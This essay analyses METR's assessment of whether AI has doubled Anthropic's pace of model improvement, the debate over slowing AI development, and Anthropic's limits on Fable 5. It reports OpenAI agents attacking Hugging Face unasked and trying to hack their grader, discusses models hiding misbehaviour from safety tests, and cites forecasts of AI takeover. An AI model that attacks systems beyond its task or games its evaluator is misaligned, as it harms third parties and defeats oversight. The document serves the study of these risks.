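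Experiments limit AI speed-ups in a different way. Suppose a medical trial takes four years from plan to publication, including two months of writing. AI that halves the writing time brings the result forward by one month, or about 2%. The patients in the trial don't recover any faster, but the researcher may use the saved month to write another paper, which raises her publication count.

Even where AI speeds up a task, people may use it for only part of their work. In laboratory experiments, programmers finished tasks 21% to 55% faster with AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) assumes a 30% rate of AI use and converts those results into an overall effect of 6.3% to 16.5%. Customers also have to adopt the new software, and judging by the app stores, they have no more time for it than before.

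These limits can change. Autocomplete only helped people write code, whereas agents now open pull requests themselves and automated reviewers check them. The company in He's study got past its shortage of reviewers by letting people skip reviewing a growing share of the code. This removed a bottleneck if the automated reviewers catch the faults that people used to catch. Otherwise, the company has postponed some of the work its extra output creates, and we can't tell which happened from a few months of stable figures for reverted changes.

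## An outside assessment of Anthropic and its threshold for acceleration

Counts of released software or published papers can't show whether AI is making AI models improve faster. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for such acceleration. Under the current version, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate the company had previously sustained and AI is a plausible cause.

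The threshold dates from March 2025, when Anthropic split an older one into two: AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic tied both thresholds to specific safeguards. The current policy centres on a roadmap of safety work and on risk reports, with rules for outside review.

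METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the threshold an early warning. Crossing it removes one reason for thinking that Anthropic's models won't cause a catastrophe, which is that research still moves at the speed people are used to. It doesn't mean that the models are about to cause one.

OpenAI set levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A company that had doubled its rate of progress would be far short of that pace.

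### What METR could see

METR assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published the assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews at the company.

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic's internal records. According to the extracts quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), these included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration,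 collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on scores Anthropic had recorded.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

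METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. This check was the part of the planned assessment most relevant to the worry that safety work will fall behind. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the change.

### Dividing one slope by another

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. If we plot each model's score against its date, the slope of the line is the rate of progress. A simple way to look for a change is to fit a line that can bend at a chosen date $t_0$:

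$$\text{score} = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0), \qquad \text{acceleration} = \frac{b+c}{b}$$

Here $b$ is the old slope and $b+c$ is the new one. Using October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimated that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after it as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. If that were the old slope, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean about 26 points a year, with an interval of about 20 to 38. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

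The answer depends on the period chosen for the old slope. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the third.

| The third year compared with | Earlier rate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The slower earlier year | 10 points | 3 |
| The average of both earlier years | 15 points | 2 |
| The faster earlier year | 20 points | 1.5 |

All three figures are calculated correctly from the same data. Anthropic's threshold uses the *fastest* earlier rate that it sustained, so if a year counts as sustained, the most demanding comparison applies. METR's overall judgement uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, and METR warned that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had a faster stretch long enough to count, a twofold acceleration over METR's baseline could fall short of the threshold.

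### One jump or a lasting change

It is also hard to tell from a handful of recent models whether the line has become steeper or one model has jumped above it. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through the earlier models, which is roughly five months of progress at the old rate. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the line. Someone who knew of only these two could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had made one unusually good model and that its pace hadn't changed. A single jump of 5.8 points would raise that year's growth to 19.4 points, or 1.43 times the old rate, and growth would then return to the old rate.

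The unreleased models make this explanation less likely. The Indian Express reports that METR saw data on three recent ones, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by the date when most Anthropic staff got access. Thezvi thinks a single jump was defensible on the public models alone, but argues that the additional points rule it out. He also notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 once the data included these models. METR concluded more cautiously that they had made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

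So anyone relying on public releases would have been several months behind and would have missed the models Anthropic's researchers were already using in their own work.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions that turn benchmark results into points on a scale. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

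The range is so wide partly because capability has no natural unit. Building an index requires assuming how much harder some tasks are than others, and METR's result was sensitive to that assumption. Suppose three successive models solve 50%, 90% and 99% of the problems on a test. In percentage points, progress slowed sharply, from a gain of 40 to a gain of 9. But failures fell fivefold and then tenfold, which looks more like an acceleration. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the two gains are 2.2 and 2.4, so progress was nearly steady.

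None of these scales is the true one, and the choice between them matters most when models score near the top of a test. Bot Mutiny notes that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly *saturated*, meaning that the best models already solve nearly everything in them. Most of the information about the newest models, on which the estimate depends, then comes from a few very hard problems.

METR got an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it suggested two explanations for the gap between this and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was and favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would favour the higher figure, because the other companies' scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

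Most of METR's team, after weighing all this along with the evidence they couldn't publish, judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

That is a broad range, but people in this field had not expected a doubling. In April, Redwood Research guessed that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, which by Greenblatt's formulas would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing supplies of computing power. Its staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's records. This makes it less likely that their expectations shaped their conclusion, though readers can't check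 whether the records justified the change.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer. METR was unsure how far they carry over to broader, vaguer work. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says the acceleration might be overstated because the index focuses on checkable tasks, but also that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

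### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

METR, which saw the figures, was much more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to scale up its training runs faster. Training compute had been growing for years, and that growth had also contributed to the old rate of progress. If it continued at the same pace, it would contribute the same amount each year, so only faster growth in compute could help to explain why progress had sped up.

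Faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments could still explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli argued, as described earlier, that it explains enough to bring AI's share below half, and an unchanged trend in training runs doesn't refute that. Hiring could also have contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the company's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI.

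The interviews suggest how AI could be responsible for most of the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. METR gave little weight to the polls in which staff claimed to be 12 times as productive, but it found the interviews and surveys together consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

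Consistency is a weak test, and the 80% figure implies that AI less than doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2. AI then multiplied the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.67. The table repeats the calculation for METR's lower and higher figures, assuming the same 80% share.

| Total acceleration | Pace with other causes alone | Factor due to AI |
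|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.14 |

For AI to double the pace by itself, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7. METR's central estimates roughly meet Anthropic's threshold if it requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible main cause, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling. The distinction also affects Cotra's figure of about 10 for researcher uplift, since she assumed that AI had caused the whole acceleration.

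For now, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for limits that might stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant limit and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

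METR was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is compatible with the backlog of experiments that researchers described to Forethought, because a shortage of computing power can slow research for years without ending the acceleration.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could say that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. Thezvi quotes METR as saying it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

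Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

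The second reason is coherent. If faster AI research is dangerous, instructions for it are dangerous too, and a company that limits how much its models help rival researchers can hardly publish its best methods. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons led to any particular deletion. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration itself. A rival might learn where to look from a figure for how much faster one stage of training has become, but that figure is far less useful than the technique behind it.

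METR repeated Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it. It wrote that the public now has to depend on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal given the stakes. The missing evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. It would help to have other people examine it, because they might interpret it differently.

There are options between publishing everything and redacting most of it. Thezvi wants the United States Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government body or a second group of reviewers could also read the evidence in confidence and say whether they agreed with METR, without giving competitors anything to copy. Either would need enough technical staff to form its own view, and every extra reader makes a leak somewhat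 more likely.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic went on to write in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

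METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

METR's objection is fair. The public sentence was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out that the estimate was uncertain and close to the threshold. A reader could not have told whether Anthropic thought the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic had some reason to report a figure below 2, because it believed its estimate was, if anything, too high, but it could have given both the estimate and that reason.

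METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the February risk report, partly because Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation. METR says it found such a speed-up six months later.

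Cotra went further than her colleagues. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. In the filing for its stock-market listing, which was planned for later in November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Companies tend to list many risks in such filings because investors can sue over omissions. Still, the warning gave readers a better idea than the August report had of how close Anthropic was.

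These positions are closer than they sound. Nobody in the dispute puts the acceleration far from 2, and the published evidence can't distinguish 1.8 from 2.2. The disagreement between "not yet" and "already" is mostly about whether Anthropic must show that it is below the threshold or someone else must show that it is above, and the evidence is too imprecise to show either.

Anthropic has acted cautiously in similar cases before. After its bioweapon-planning trial, it applied stricter protections although the uplift fell just short of its threshold, and it was similarly cautious when it classified Mythos 5. The same practice here would have meant treating the acceleration threshold as met in August, when Anthropic said in a private report that it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2. One argument for treating the cases differently is that a false alarm about bioweapons mainly prevents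 some users from getting answers about biology, whereas a false alarm about acceleration could lead a company to slow its whole research programme. But that depends on what the company has to do when the threshold is met, and a mistaken early warning would do little harm if it triggered only more scrutiny.

McCandlish wrote on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic could settle two of the disputed points by stating which earlier period counts as its fastest sustained rate, and whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only be a plausible cause of most of it. Doing so would not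 require confidential evidence or help competitors train models faster.

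## Whether faster research is a hazard in itself

If METR is right, Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to. That is dangerous only if several other things are also true. The full argument has four premises:

1. AI makes research faster.
2. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive sooner.
3. The safeguards against them don't speed up as much.
4. Slowing the research would help protection more than it would hurt.

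The evidence that AI makes research faster is strongest for AI research, but even there it comes mainly from one company and from tasks that are easy to check. In other sciences, the evidence that AI reduces the work that tasks take and increases the number of papers is better than the evidence that it speeds up discovery.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a widely discussed case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12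 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His two concerns reinforce each other, because faster growth in capabilities leaves developers less time between a failure that does little damage and a similar one that does a lot.

### When a safeguard loses the race

Suppose a dangerous capability is 10 years away and the safeguard against it is 8 years away. AI then makes work on the capability twice as fast and work on the safeguard 1.5 times as fast. The capability arrives after 5 years and the safeguard after about 5.3, so the world is unprotected for four months. This happens even though nobody intended harm and the safeguard arrived almost three years earlier than it would have without AI.

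If $c$ is the speed-up for the capability and $s$ the speed-up for the safeguard, the safeguard comes first when

$$\frac{8}{s} < \frac{10}{c}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > 0.8\,c$$

The table keeps the capability's speed-up at 2, so that it always arrives after 5 years.

| Speed-up for the safeguard | Safeguard arrives after | Compared with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 3 years late |
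| 1.5 | 5.3 years | 4 months late |
| 1.6 | 5 years | At the same time |
| 2 | 4 years | 1 year early |
| 2.67 | 3 years | 2 years early |

Because the safeguard had a head start, it can speed up a little less than the capability and still be ready first. But if both go twice as fast, its lead shrinks from two years to one, which could be a problem if people need two years to put the safeguard into use.

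Some of the work may not speed up at all. If three of the safeguard's eight years are spent passing a law, and AI can shorten only the other five, safety research has to go more than 2.5 times as fast for the safeguard to be finished before the capability arrives. If work on the capability speeds up by a factor of more than about 3.3, the capability arrives in less than three years, and the safeguard can't be finished first however fast safety research goes.

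### Which capabilities arrive sooner

Faster AI research won't necessarily bring every dangerous capability closer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, along with other work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics.

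Hacking fits this description fairly well, because a program can test whether an attack got into a system. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work and good judgement about what to try, which are much harder to practise on a computer. A narrow acceleration would therefore probably increase the danger from cyberattacks sooner than the danger from biological weapons.

The division may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover, for instance, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would make those models better at many other things.

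### Whether the acceleration compounds

Amodei worries that progress could keep accelerating beyond a single doubling if better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without additional researchers or computing power.

By one estimate, making algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capabilities. But improvements get harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. AI can supply that extra effort by itself only if each 4.5-point gain doubles the amount of research a company can do.

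The general condition is

$$r \times x \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1. The number 6.5 converts growth in algorithmic efficiency into points on the index, and $x$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the index. The loop sustains itself if $x$ is above about 0.15, or 15% per point.

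To estimate $x$, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

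Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from different levels of trust in the staff survey. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to lower uplifts.

| Uplift gained over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) | How much stronger it would have to be |
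|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.16 | 6 times |

These figures are based on counting a gain in researchers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort. This overstates the loop's strength, because research also needs computing power. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, even a fourfold uplift gives a strength of only 0.31.

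The value of $r$ could also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1, and a 9% gain per point would be enough to sustain the loop. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than before, which would lower $r$. A reasonable central guess is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this depends on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

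A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.5, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. METR's finding that progress has doubled is therefore compatible with the loop not yet being self-sustaining.

It is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. If he measures strength in the same way, his range is 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn a 10% improvement into one of only 11% to 12.5%. METR's central figures imply that AI has multiplied the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 1.67, and a lasting increase of that size would require a strength of about 0.4. But one fast year doesn't refute Naam's estimate, because a sudden uplift can raise the pace for a while before the easier discoveries run out.

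Both estimates, and Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration yet, date from September, before METR published its assessment in November. Of the three, METR's report contradicts Naam's argument most directly, but some of his other evidence still stands. Even on research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed only 86% without help, according to OpenAI figures he cites. In October, Naam added in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel helps them solve more problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones.

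After METR's report, the economics blogger Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, reviewed the dispute in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. He cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. For the opposing view, he cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics. Models improved extremely quickly at mathematics once they could practise on thousands of problems with checkable answers, and Patel argues that AI research is checkable in the same way.

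Patel's argument works better for some parts of AI research than for others. A model can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster, but testing a new design for a large model takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could produce a *growth spurt* that stalls. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar doubt about data. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, but other subjects may still need examples from people or the real world.

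Others became much more worried after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little below 50%. These forecasts show how seriously some well-informed people took the report, but they aren't new measurements of the loop.

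### Whether safeguards speed up too

AI also helps the people working on safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the same systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Some direct evidence that AI helps safety research comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on a problem about supervising stronger models, though their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

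That problem had a score to measure progress, but much of safety research has none. If a model learns to hide its misbehaviour, researchers may see their test results improve while the model becomes no safer. AI could then appear to speed up safety research as much as capabilities research, even if it has not.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about whether people can keep control of research that AI does for them. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. AI can also help check the work. But agents produce much more work to check, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. If staff used to check all 100 of a team's weekly experiments, and AI triples the number of experiments but only doubles the number staff can check, they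 will check 200 experiments a week and leave 100 unchecked.

Safety research also depends on progress in capabilities. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023, when some people first called for one, would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so he thinks extra time would now be useful. In the race example, stopping work on the capability too early could therefore delay the safeguard too.

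Governments are the safeguard least likely to speed up. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, while AI has gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Chan and colleagues add that time pressure can lead to bad rules, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, though rapid progress might also push governments to act.

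The premise that safeguards will lag is therefore fairly convincing for laws and institutions. It is plausible but untested for technical safety work, because no company has published a comparison of how much AI speeds up its safety researchers and its capabilities researchers. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with staff surveys and tests of AI on both kinds of research, which would be much easier than trials.

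### What a slowdown would buy

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: running AI companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

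He considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. One of his proposals in November was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Safety researchers could still use the model, so the rule would slow capabilities research more than safety research.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of such delays. The results are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

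| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic will try as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also plans to delay a large training run by six weeks while its other research continues. In Lifland's model, this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

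Whether a delay of a few months would help depends on how late the safeguards are. In the race example, the safeguard came four months after the capability, so delaying only the capability by four months would make the two arrive together. If the safeguard were ten years late, the same delay would hardly help. Amodei's hope for a year or two implies the necessary safety work is fairly close. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough.

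Smith takes the most pessimistic view of what a slowdown can do. He argues that if AI progress is going to become explosive, halving the pace might delay that point from 2032 to 2037 but wouldn't prevent it, and safety research would be left behind as soon as it came. He thinks only a complete halt would work, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. This is a good objection to relying on delay alone. But five years would be very valuable if researchers could finish the safeguard in that time, and Smith mostly assumes they couldn't.

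A slowdown also has to include competitors. If one careful company holds back for a year and its rivals don't, dangerous capabilities will still arrive almost as soon, but from developers who may take fewer precautions. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

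Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Lifland replies that the lead is much shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He wants American companies to pause now, partly to show China that they are serious, and then wants to try to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would have the companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

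### What a slowdown would cost

People also die when treatments are delayed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown would delay treatments that save a million lives a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill a billion people. On average, the slowdown saves more lives than the delay loses if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a slowdown would reduce it enough.

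The estimate of a million lives may be too high. Researchers could keep using existing models while companies built new ones more slowly, and a clinical trial takes years whether or not AI designed the drug. A one-year slowdown limited to the most capable models would probably delay new treatments by less than a year.

Another argument against slowing down is that AI already spreads slowly enough to give the world time to adapt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

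This is somewhat reassuring about jobs, though Smith points out that new technologies often spread quickly within an industry once they become useful enough. It is much less reassuring about attacks, because a hacker can use a model before the rest of the economy adopts it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need customers to adopt them first.

### Where speed alone matters

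The case for treating speed itself as a hazard is strongest in AI research, for three reasons. Advances in AI can speed up further AI research. A more capable general-purpose model is better at many things, including some its developers didn't set out to improve. And a model can do damage without a malicious user, so screening users doesn't remove the danger.

Biology is different because faster progress doesn't automatically make the next discovery faster, and nearly all of the work is useful. A model that halves the time a hospital laboratory needs to analyse samples creates little danger, but one that gives a hostile group a skill it lacked could be very dangerous even if the field as a whole advances no faster. So in most of biology, the risk depends mainly on what a particular user becomes able to do.

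Speed could still matter in biology if AI shortened the design of new pathogens much more than the development of vaccines. Vaccine trials take time that AI can't remove, like the three years of legislation in the race example. But an attacker also has slow laboratory work to do, so it isn't clear which side would gain more. State weapons programmes are another exception, since they may already have the skills they need and use AI only to move faster.

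In most other sciences, neither speed nor new abilities give much reason for concern. If AI helps historians read more archives or astronomers classify more galaxies, nobody has to build a defence before they finish. The exceptions are particular results, such as a mathematical method that breaks widely used encryption. Such a method would be dangerous because of what it let people do, even if the rest of mathematics had not sped up.

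## Limits placed on researchers' use of AI models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with AI development and biology. It worried mainly about the speed of AI development and about what malicious users might become able to do with biology. It enforced the limits with *classifiers*, separate models that screen requests and answers. Classifiers can use little more than the text of a conversation, so they will sometimes block a harmless researcher or miss a dangerous one.

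### The hidden limit on AI development

According to a passage of the original system card quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing *frontier* (the most advanced) language models. The three examples given were pretraining pipelines (which run the first and largest stage of a model's training), systems for spreading training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

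In cybersecurity and biology, a flagged request would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. In AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, and retraining a small part of the model.

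Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations would depend on how much traffic they sent. The limit would affect 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

The stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers Anthropic least wanted to help were also the most willing to break that rule. In the revised card, Anthropic also cites its worry about the overall pace of AI development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports a later clarification that the main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans achieve very little.

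Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the limit. The restrictions appear in the revised card's table of contents as "competitive use safeguards". Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, considers it legitimate for a company to stop rivals from using its product to build theirs, and suspects that Anthropic had mixed motives. The commercial motive doesn't make the safety reason false, but Anthropic would have wanted this limit even if faster AI research were perfectly safe, so imposing it is poor evidence that such research is dangerous.

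On June 10, after a day of protest, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limit visible. Goldman quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic would send flagged requests in its apps to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as with biology requests. By default, it would refuse flagged requests made through the API, the interface that programmers use to build on Claude, and give a reason.

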